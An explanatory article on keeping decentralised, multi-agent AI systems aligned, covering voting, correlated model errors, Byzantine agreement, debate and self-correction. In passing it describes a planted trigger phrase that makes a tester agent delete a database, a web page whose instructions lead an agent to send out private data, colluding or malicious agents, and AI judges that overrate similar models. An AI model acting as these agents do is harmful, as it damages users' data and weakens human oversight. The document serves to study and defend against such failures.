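# Whether modular, distributed AI systems can stay aligned without a central controller

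## What a modular system without a central controller is

A modular AI system consists of several parts that each compute their own outputs and pass them to one another. The parts may be sections of one neural network, or separate programs that exchange messages over the internet. The system is aligned if its behaviour conforms to people's values, their rules or a written specification. In many designs, a central controller directs the other parts and corrects their mistakes. Other designs have no central controller, and it is an open question whether and how they can stay aligned over months or years of use.

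### A team that writes software

A company might have a team of language models write its billing software. A planner turns each feature request into tasks, a coder writes a patch, a reviewer reads it and asks for changes, and a tester runs it. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues sketch a similar team that also includes an information retriever and a monitor.

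Each member of the billing team is an agent, meaning a language model that has a role and can send messages and take actions such as editing a file. A module is a part of a single program or network that has its own function and share of resources, such as memory or computing time. The model behind the coder may well contain modules. A component is any part of a system that computes its own outputs, so agents and modules are both components. Others use these terms more loosely. For instance, Hyland and colleagues count humans as agents.

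The reference standard is the set of human values, rules or specifications people use to judge the system's behaviour. For the billing team, it might include the feature request, data protection law and the company's own policies. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between completing the assigned task, respecting fundamental human values and following the preferences of particular users. A patch can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example if it computes every invoice correctly but copies customers' card numbers into a log file.

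Collective alignment is the conformity of the whole system's behaviour to the reference standard. It does not follow from the good behaviour of each component. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal example. At each step an agent can halt, ask to run a program, or send a message that is added to the context of both sender and receiver. A system is unsafe if any agent ever requests a program on a forbidden list, and an agent is "safe in isolation" if a system that contains only that agent is safe on every input. Suppose agent α never requests any program, and agent β halts on every input when it is alone. Both are safe in isolation, but the pair is unsafe. Since α makes no requests, the forbidden request must come from β, and only a message from α can have triggered it. In the billing team, α might be a planner that only writes notes, and β a tester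 that deletes the database when a note contains a certain phrase.

A few more terms describe what can happen to the team as it works:

- Drift is gradual movement of the system's behaviour away from the reference standard. The reviewer lets a small shortcut through, later reviews take the approved code as their model, and after a year the software breaks rules that nobody ever repealed.
- Correlated errors are errors that several components tend to make on the same cases, as a coder and a reviewer may do if both are copies of one language model.
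- Selection is any process that gives some components more resources, influence or copies than others according to a measured result. A script that sends more tasks to whichever coder passes the most tests is selection.

### Three meanings of "no central controller"

A central controller is whatever has authority over the whole system. It may be a coordinator, a common evaluator or a human overseer, and the meaning of "no central controller" depends on which of these is missing.

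A coordinator is a component that assigns work to the others or checks it while the system runs. Much of the literature calls it an orchestrator, and Hyland and colleagues say its jobs include splitting up tasks, routing information, allocating resources and verifying results. In the billing team, the planner is a coordinator, and so is the reviewer if every patch needs its approval. The company could remove both roles and have the agents take tasks from a shared list, comment on one another's patches and merge whatever a majority accepts.

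A common evaluator is a single measure or objective that applies to every component. The reorganised team still has one if every patch is run against the same tests. An evaluator can also be applied before the system runs. When a developer trains a whole network on one objective, that objective shapes every module, even if no module directs the others afterwards. Agents that different firms have trained for different purposes have no common evaluator.

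Human authority over the whole means that some person or organisation can change or stop the entire system. The company can switch off its billing team whether or not the team has a planner. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security, notes that practical designs often combine decentralised work with centralised "circuit breakers". One example is a cap that halts all the agents when their total spending reaches it, but otherwise leaves them free to organise themselves. A breaker that also checks the agents' actions for conflicts is doing part of a coordinator's job.

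A system may therefore lack one of these controllers and have the others.

| System | Coordinator while it runs | Common evaluator or objective | Human authority over the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing team with planner and reviewer | Yes | Yes, the test suite | Yes, the company |
| Billing team with a shared task list and majority approval | No | Yes, the test suite | Yes, the company |
| Network with a router that picks modules for each input | Yes, the router | Yes, the training objective | Yes, the developer |
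| Disaster-relief agents of several governments and organisations | No, the agents negotiate | Only in part | No |

Evidence about one row does not apply to another. If the second billing team behaves well for a year, that may be because of the test suite or the engineers who could intervene, and the relief agents have neither.

### From one network to many owners

The smallest scale is a single network with several modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router activates only a few "expert" subnetworks for each token (a word or a piece of one). One developer trains the whole network and can retrain all of it, but the modules exchange numbers that people cannot easily read.

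The next level up consists of agents that a single developer runs, such as the billing team. They exchange text, so an engineer can read the log, replace the reviewer or rewrite its instructions.

At the largest scale, the agents belong to many owners. Carichon and colleagues describe an example in which agents for a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a commercial logistics provider must deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. The agents negotiate over airspace, routes and supplies. All the owners want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian organisation prefers to distribute it by need, each government would put its own citizens first, and the logistics provider considers costs and contracts. The owners dispute the reference standard itself, so collective alignment has no definite meaning until they agree on one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025)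 says that multi-agent problems typically involve several stakeholders with a range of objectives and values.

Such systems already exist. Hyland and colleagues point to Moltbook, a social network where personal AI agents exchange free text with little human oversight. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sets out a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries.

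### Minsky, Drexler and Ngo on many parts

The idea that many parts can do the work of one mind is older than language models. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky proposed to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". He called these parts agents, though they are closer to modules in the sense above. His theory is about how intelligence arises, not how to keep it safe, but he did discuss control. In *The Self*, a draft book chapter, Minsky (2005) rejected the idea that a single Self is in charge of the mind, but he also warned that conflicts among a person's "sub-personalities" cause trouble, because some may make rash decisions and others may try to take over. According to a reader's notes on the chapter, *The Single Self idea keeps us from wasting time about difficult questions* (2008), control is kept dispersed because a person would probably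 die if one part of the mind could take over the rest.

Minsky worried separately about dangerous programs, and his argument does not depend on whether a program has one part or many. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) feared that people would let powerful programs choose how to achieve people's goals and find out too late that the programs had misread those goals. He thought programs that increase their own powers would be worse, because a slight accident of design could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

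In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued at length for building AI systems from many parts on safety grounds. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, replaces a single superintelligent agent with a large collection of services that each perform bounded tasks, such as translation or engineering design. One of these services develops new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task.

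Drexler argued against the assumption that a system of capable, rational agents must act as one big agent with goals of its own. He starts from the expected-utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under this theorem, if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, some function u assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent always picks the action a with the highest expected value, Σ p(o | a) · u(o), where the sum runs over the outcomes o. These conditions are easy to meet, so meeting them doesn't make an agent a relentless maximiser. An agent that acts only once cannot make inconsistent choices, and a translation program that turns one string into another cannot violate the conditions either, however much knowledge it draws on. Rational components therefore need not have broad ambitions. Their utilities also don't add up to a utility for the whole, because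 there is no canonical way to combine them, and game theory supplies cases in which rational agents end up with an outcome that could be better for some without being worse for the others.

Separate components also have practical advantages in Drexler's account. Developers can test each one alone, reuse those that have proved stable, and use some services to criticise the proposals of others. A client can ask two competing services the same question. A component that is a fixed function cannot adapt its behaviour to suit another component's purpose, which rules out one form of collusion.

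All this shows that a system of services need not turn into a single agent, but not that the system will do what people want, which Drexler did not claim. He expected services to routinely interact in unintended, perverse ways, and he left the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour to further study. His checks also depend on diversity among the components, which he called essential. Diversity is harder to achieve when the coder, the reviewer and the tester all run on the same language model.

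*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) describes many artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with abilities as broad as a person's, working together as people do. Modules share a single training objective, but these AGIs don't, and they cooperate because it suits the incentives of each. Unlike Drexler's services, they are fairly similar to one another, perhaps copies of one original, and any of them might have large-scale goals.

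Ngo found reasons to think a collective would be safer than a single system, and reasons to think it would be more dangerous. Members of a collective must pass information in some standard language, which people may be able to read, and their different goals may conflict and leave the whole less single-minded. But competition among members could push the group towards dangerous behaviour, and a collective may be harder to retrain because it is hard to assign credit to individual members. If an agent starts to learn a new skill and at first gets in the way of the others, the shared reward falls and the agent learns to stop trying. Ngo concluded that safety would depend mainly on how developers train the individual members, and that if the collective and the single system were trained in the same way, it is much less clear which to prefer.

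Readers of the essay raised two objections that still matter. One was that a narrow channel between agents may not make their messages more legible, because well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone without the key. The other was that the line between one AI and many is blurred. As a possible test, the same commenter suggested cutting every cable between two sets of computers and counting them as two systems if each side still pursues goals. The billing team would still be hard to classify, because its agents have narrow roles, like Drexler's services, but may all be copies of one general model, like the members of Ngo's collective.

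### The case for deliberately limited agents

Hyland and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately limit each agent and get breadth from combining them. They define an agent as bounded with respect to a set of goals if some constraint on its information, architecture, resources or available actions prevents it from attaining all of them perfectly, or from pursuing them without penalty. The constraint can be hard, like a permission system or a fixed computing budget, or soft, like a penalty on side effects. In a company's office assistant, for example, they say no single agent should have access to private user data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication at the same time. With all three, instructions on a malicious web page could cause the agent to send the data out.

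The limits are meant to keep any one part of a modular system from becoming strong enough to control the rest, which would make the system a monolith in practice. They should also make the system easier to inspect, because engineers can check a narrow agent against a short contract listing what it may receive, produce and access, and can watch the messages between agents for signs of collusion. In exchange, the paper accepts less general capability for the same amount of computing.

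Hyland and colleagues concede that interactions among bounded agents may be harder to predict than one model's behaviour, that some tasks are hard to divide, and that planning or persuasion can serve good or bad ends. They also acknowledge that the coordinator "could become the new monolith". If coordination requires a general agent with access to everything, that agent poses the same danger the modular design was meant to avoid. Their remedies include coordinators with narrow mandates, several coordinators that check one another, and referral of critical decisions to humans. Most of these remedies weaken the coordinator without removing it, so the proposal is better read as a case for limited central control than for none.

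It is also a position paper that relies heavily on analogies with organisms, firms and markets. The pair α and β remains a problem for it because each would pass a contract that tested it alone. Engineers would catch β only if the contract covered the messages that other agents might send.

### Proposed means of staying aligned

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a system aligned without a coordinator, but each still needs something that applies to the whole system, such as a voting rule or a score. In voting, several components answer the same question and a fixed rule combines their answers into one decision. In self-correction, components criticise their own or one another's outputs and then revise them. Recalibration means periodically comparing the system's behaviour with a standard and adjusting the components when the behaviour deviates from it. In competition for resources,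 components gain or lose computing time, memory or influence based on how well they perform, sometimes through auctions or other market rules. Selection over generations copies the agents that score best, usually with some variation, and discards the others.

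## Voting among components

Voting is the simplest way to get a reliable answer from unreliable components without putting one of them in charge. The billing team could replace its reviewer with five agents that each accept or reject a patch, and merge only patches that at least three accept. A single agent's mistake would not be enough to merge a bad patch. How much the team gains depends on how often each agent is right and whether the agents make mistakes on the same patches.

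### How a majority can beat its members

Suppose an odd number n of components answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of n. With five components that are each right 80% of the time, exactly three are right in 20% of cases, exactly four in 41% and all five in 33%. The majority is therefore right 94% of the time.

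The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, states that if voters are better than chance and vote independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If independent voters are worse than chance, the majority becomes less accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches zero.

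| Components | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right | Limit as the number grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 80% of the time, independent errors | 94% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent errors | 32% | 15% | 0% |
| Each right 80% of the time, but all fail together in 10% of cases | 89% | just under 90% | 90% |

The components in the last row are as accurate as those in the first: each is right 80% of the time. But they all fail together in 10% of cases, so each must be right in 8/9 of the remaining cases. A majority of five is right in 98.8% of those remaining cases, which is 89% of all cases (0.9 × 98.8%). Adding components can raise the 98.8%, but it can't prevent the shared failures, so overall accuracy can't exceed 90%.

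Majority voting can have an accuracy ceiling even when components' errors are only partly correlated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, a 2026 paper on choosing models for an ensemble, proves this when each component errs if a hidden score falls below a threshold, and the scores of any two components have correlation ρ. As the number of components grows, the majority's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ), where e is the error rate of one component and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If e is 20% and ρ is 0.5, adding components cannot bring the majority's error rate below about 12%.

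### Von Neumann's unreliable machine

A vote at the end of a long computation is little use if the computation went wrong halfway through. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), a set of lectures published in 1956, works out how to place votes throughout a machine. The machine's basic part, the majority organ, has three inputs and one output, and it passes on whatever signal at least two of the inputs carry.

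Let each input be wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and let the organ itself malfunction with probability ε. At least two inputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1% and η is 10%, one vote cuts the error to 3.7%. If a designer builds three copies of the whole arrangement, lets them vote, and keeps repeating this, the error settles at about 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last organ fails that often and nothing after it corrects its errors. If ε is 1/6 or more, each repetition pushes the error towards 50%, where the output carries no information about the input.

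Triplication also requires many more components, since each further step in the computation roughly triples the number of organs. Von Neumann's alternative, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of wires. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle carry a signal, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% do, it means no. After each operation, "restoring organs" take votes among small groups of wires and push the bundle back towards all or none of its wires carrying a signal, so no single organ decides the result. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from parts that fail 0.5% of the time, would need 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. Gács (1986) later made the general point that any information stored in a machine with unreliable parts will decay unless the machine actively maintains it.

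Von Neumann assumed that every organ has the same fixed chance of failure, regardless of its inputs and history, though he said this was unrealistic. His design also requires shuffling the wires in each bundle at random between votes, because otherwise the same errors can keep coinciding and the machine may perpetuate its mistakes. He treated failures as random, but a language model's mistakes often come from its training, which every copy shares, so the copies can make the same mistakes.

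### Independent programmers with the same bugs

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Software engineers hoped that versions written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

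Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

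The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared faults. Being taught in the same classroom did not explain them either, since all the shared faults they had analysed appeared at both universities.

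The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may deliver less reliability than the independence formula predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, no experiment can show that versions fail independently.

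The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be cost, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made code cheap, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again. Whether the new versions fail independently depends on the models that write them.

### Correlated errors among language models

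Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

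Forecasting errors are also correlated across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and reports pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

To see what this does to a vote, consider how much the share of right answers varies from case to case. For N components that are each right with probability p, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that share as

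p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is now the average correlation between two components' being right. Independent components would have only the first factor. By this measure, N correlated votes carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

Kohli applied this formula to a panel of nine models from seven model families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With that correlation, adding more models could not raise this number above about 2.6.

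The panel was right 72.0% of the time. A simulated panel whose judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently was right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to accurate models barely helped. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

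People often disagree about sentence pairs like these, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on a task with fixed answers, where models had to pick the better of two responses. The models in the panel date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Panels of these newer models may be no better if more accurate models make more similar errors, as Kim and colleagues found.

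*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% versus 90.5%). At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases, and voting could not identify the few that were right.

### Models that judge other models

Correlated errors do more damage when one model checks another's work, because the checker is most likely to miss the errors it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, using their own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared wrong answers as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong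 when its own were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested AI judges that assess free-form answers without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models as (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement), where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Nine models marked other models' answers to questions from a hard general-knowledge test. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Better models tend to be both more similar to a good judge and more often right, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, and correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the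 time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

For the billing team, this means five reviewers built on the same model as the coder could all approve a patch and still provide little more assurance than one.

### When some components lie

The examples so far assume that every component accurately reports its vote to a program that counts the votes. The whole team depends on that program, just as von Neumann's triplicated machine depends on its last organ. If the agents instead count the votes themselves by sending messages to one another, a faulty agent can send a yes vote to one agent and a no vote to another, and those two agents will get different totals.

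Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), where generals must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. A Byzantine component can behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages. Reaching agreement despite f such components requires at least 3f + 1 components in total, unless messages carry unforgeable signatures.

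Without signed messages, three components cannot reliably agree if one of them sends false messages. Suppose A sends C an instruction to reject a patch, and B reports to C that A's instruction was to merge it. Either A sent two different instructions or B misreported the one it received, and C cannot tell which. If A signed its messages, B could prove its report by forwarding the original to C.

Four components are enough to tolerate one that sends false messages. A sends its instruction to B, C and D, and each of them relays what it received to the other two. Each then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If A is faulty, B, C and D relay its messages accurately, so all three have the same set of versions and reach the same decision. If D is faulty, B receives the true instruction from both A and C, which outvotes D's false report, and the same goes for C.

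With a trusted central vote counter, 2f + 1 components would be enough to outvote f faulty ones, provided all the sound ones give the same answer. To tolerate two faulty agents, the billing team would need five agents with a counter and seven without one.

Language-model agents don't reliably reach agreement even when none of them is faulty. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents different starting numbers between 0 and 50 and up to 50 rounds of messages to agree on one of those numbers. Of 600 runs, 41.6% succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Larger groups succeeded less often. With the larger model, merely mentioning in the instructions that there might be malicious agents cut the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

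The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones, and the success rate fell further. The malicious agents mostly kept the group from finishing before time ran out, and rarely got it to accept a bad value. Both models are small by current standards, and the agents had to work out how to agree through conversation. A developer could instead have ordinary code exchange and count the messages, so that the agents only decide how to vote.

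*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems reached consensus even when up to six of seven agents were malicious, far beyond the classical limit of just under a third. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem covers every possible behaviour of the faulty components, while the test covered only the attacks its designers tried. The theorem also assumes that components cannot judge a message by its content. An agent that can solve the problem itself can recognise a wrong answer however many others repeat it, but this protection is weakest on hard questions, where the agent most needs help.

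### Agreement without correctness

A Byzantine protocol ensures that the non-faulty components end up with the same value, but not that the value is right. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, there was no right number, and agreement on any honest agent's starting number counted as a success. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) treats honest but weak agents as faulty too, and scores the majority's final answer against the true one. This score is closer to what the owner of a billing team wants to know.

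Even a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent voters would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Agreement is even weaker evidence when the question concerns values. If five reviewers all learned in training that detailed logs are good practice, they may all approve a patch that illegally writes customers' card numbers to a log file, and the vote will show no sign of a problem.

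### Making components different on purpose

The usual reply is that developers should choose components that differ, and Drexler called such diversity essential. The formula for effective votes supports this. Kohli calculated that halving the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective number of votes among nine from 2.2 to 3.5 and close roughly half the gap to independent voting. People already do better than the models on this measure. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between four and six independent ones.

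Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. A panel of the best model from each family did worse than the full panel of nine, with 1.9 effective votes, because the best models erred on the same hard items.

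Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined all 4,060 possible trios from a pool of 30 models. In every trio, another member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong, so there was always room to improve on the best member. Yet the majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of trios. Several standard diversity measures did not predict which trios these would be. One was almost equivalent to low average accuracy, so a developer who maximised it would mostly be choosing worse models. The most consistent predictor was how often members failed together, with more shared failures meaning a smaller gain from voting.

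Beating the best member is a hard test, and it assumes someone knows which member is best. When Kim chose the best member on one half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of trios. Kohli notes that panels do tend to beat the average judge. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to mixed committees, and reports that their members' errors differ enough for voting to work in practice. It examines whether a system keeps giving the right answer when someone alters the input, for instance by hiding instructions in it. A mixed panel could well be useful against such attacks even if it is no more accurate than its best member on ordinary questions. An attack that fools one copy of a model will probably fool every copy, so a panel of identical copies would have all its components become faulty at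 once.

Knight and Leveson suggested designing for diversity more deliberately. They pointed out that hardware engineers don't rely on chance to make their designs differ, but look for ways several parts could fail together and change the designs to remove them. The billing team might have one agent read the patch, a conventional program recalculate a sample of old invoices, and a person check anything that touches customer data. These checks examine different things in different ways, so they may not share the same blind spots. Kohli lists mixed panels of people and models, specialist training, and different architectures among the options still to be tested.

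Any system whose components vote needs test cases with known answers to show which failures the components share. Kohli recommends calculating the number of effective votes for every panel, and Kim and colleagues advise checking each judge against true answers for each model it assesses. The components can vote without a coordinator, but the system's owner needs a common evaluator to find out whether the votes are reliable.

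## Self-correction by critique and discussion

Self-correction puts each component's answer through a loop of criticism and revision, whereas voting leaves it unchanged. The billing team's coder might reread its patch and submit a second version, or the reviewer might list problems for the coder to fix. Several agents can also discuss their answers by criticising one another's over several rounds, which researchers usually call multi-agent debate.

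A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Suppose a component is right with probability a, repairs a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability s. After one revision, it is right with probability

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r.

Revision therefore helps only if (1 − a) × r is greater than a × s. A coder that is right 80% of the time must be more than four times as likely to repair a bad patch as to spoil a good one. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as likely.

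### Outside evidence and the model's own judgement

A critic can either use outside evidence, such as a failed test, a calculator's output or a customer's account record, or rely only on the model's own judgement. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, called the latter intrinsic self-correction and found that it usually made answers worse.

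Researchers asked each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. In one version, the model decided whether to keep its answer. In the other, the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, own judgement | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
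| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, the models could not spoil a right answer, so s was zero. Huang and colleagues pointed out that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on answer keys. A developer who had the key would not need the model, but a good test suite can partly replace the key, since the coder can use the test results to decide when to leave a patch alone.

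Without such evidence, models often find faults that aren't there. *MatSciBench* (2025) reports that when five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers to materials science problems, they made 342 answers worse and 233 better. False criticisms caused 69.6% of the changes from right to wrong. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), models abandoned right answers because of a cue in the prompt that they had made a mistake, rather than the critique's content. When the researchers removed that cue, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 abandoned none of their right answers, though the test used only 20 per model.

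A component should stand firm against unsupported criticism but change its answer when the evidence is against it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures separately how often a model gives up a right answer under pushback without evidence and how often it corrects a wrong one after receiving relevant evidence. Training that makes a model less likely to give up right answers can also make it less likely to correct wrong ones. A coding component trained this way might hold out against a mistaken reviewer but also ignore a failed test.

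### What changed with newer models

Newer models do better, especially where they can check their own work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, without outside feedback. In one task, the models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Four of the models gained 14 to 30 percentage points from a second attempt, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of the cases.

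Gains were smaller on questions that are as hard to check as to answer. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. That 9.3% was more than a quarter of the answers it had first got right. In a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

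Strong models may gain less because they have fewer errors left to repair. Stav and colleagues suggest another reason: a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, may already have corrected itself in the process. The errors that remain may also be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose errors are deeper.

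These results do not overturn the 2023 finding, because Stav and colleagues chose tasks where they expected revision to work. They also did not compare a second attempt with a vote among independent answers that used the same computing time. Huang and colleagues had made that comparison for discussion. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that discussed school mathematics problems for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, were right 83.0% of the time, while a majority vote among nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time. Later comparisons at equal computing time have sometimes favored discussion and sometimes voting, according to *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026).

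### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

In a typical debate, several agents answer separately, read one another's answers and arguments, and answer again. After a few rounds, a program takes the majority answer. Any improvement could come from the discussion or the vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the two and proves that, in a simple model of debate, discussion does not raise an agent's expected belief in the right answer.

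Their proof rests on three assumptions:

- Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight.
- After each round, the agent adds one to the weight of an answer for every agent it saw give that answer, including itself.
- The agents it sees have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as it has. This is true if all the agents start out identical and all see one another.

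Under these assumptions, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value. A gambler's money is also a martingale when every bet is fair.

Suppose five identical reviewers must decide whether to reject a patch, and the right answer is to reject it. Each starts with a weight of 3 on "reject" and 2 on "merge", so its belief in the right answer is 60%. After one round, each reviewer adds the five votes to its weights. If four of the five votes were "reject", the weights become 7 and 3, and each reviewer's belief in the right answer rises to 70%.

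| Reviewers that say "reject" | Probability | Each reviewer's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |

The beliefs in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. Some discussions move the reviewers towards the right answer and others move them away, and the two effects cancel. A vote would be right 68.3% of the time before the discussion and 66.7% of the time after it. The later vote is less accurate because all five reviewers have updated on the same answers, which makes them more likely to be wrong together. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also notes that debate can change the correlation between agents without making them more accurate on average.

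The theorem also applies to a single agent. If the agent sees only its own previous answers, each answer increases the weight the agent gives to that answer, but its expected belief in the right answer again stays the same.

Choi and colleagues then ran debates among five copies of a small model on seven tests. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, a vote without discussion 76.9%, and a vote after two rounds of discussion 73.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.3%. Voting alone added about 5 and 10 points, and discussion before the vote reduced each gain by about 3 points. Qwen's entire loss from discussion came from two mathematics tests. On the other five, voting after discussion scored the same as voting alone or up to 2.7 points higher.

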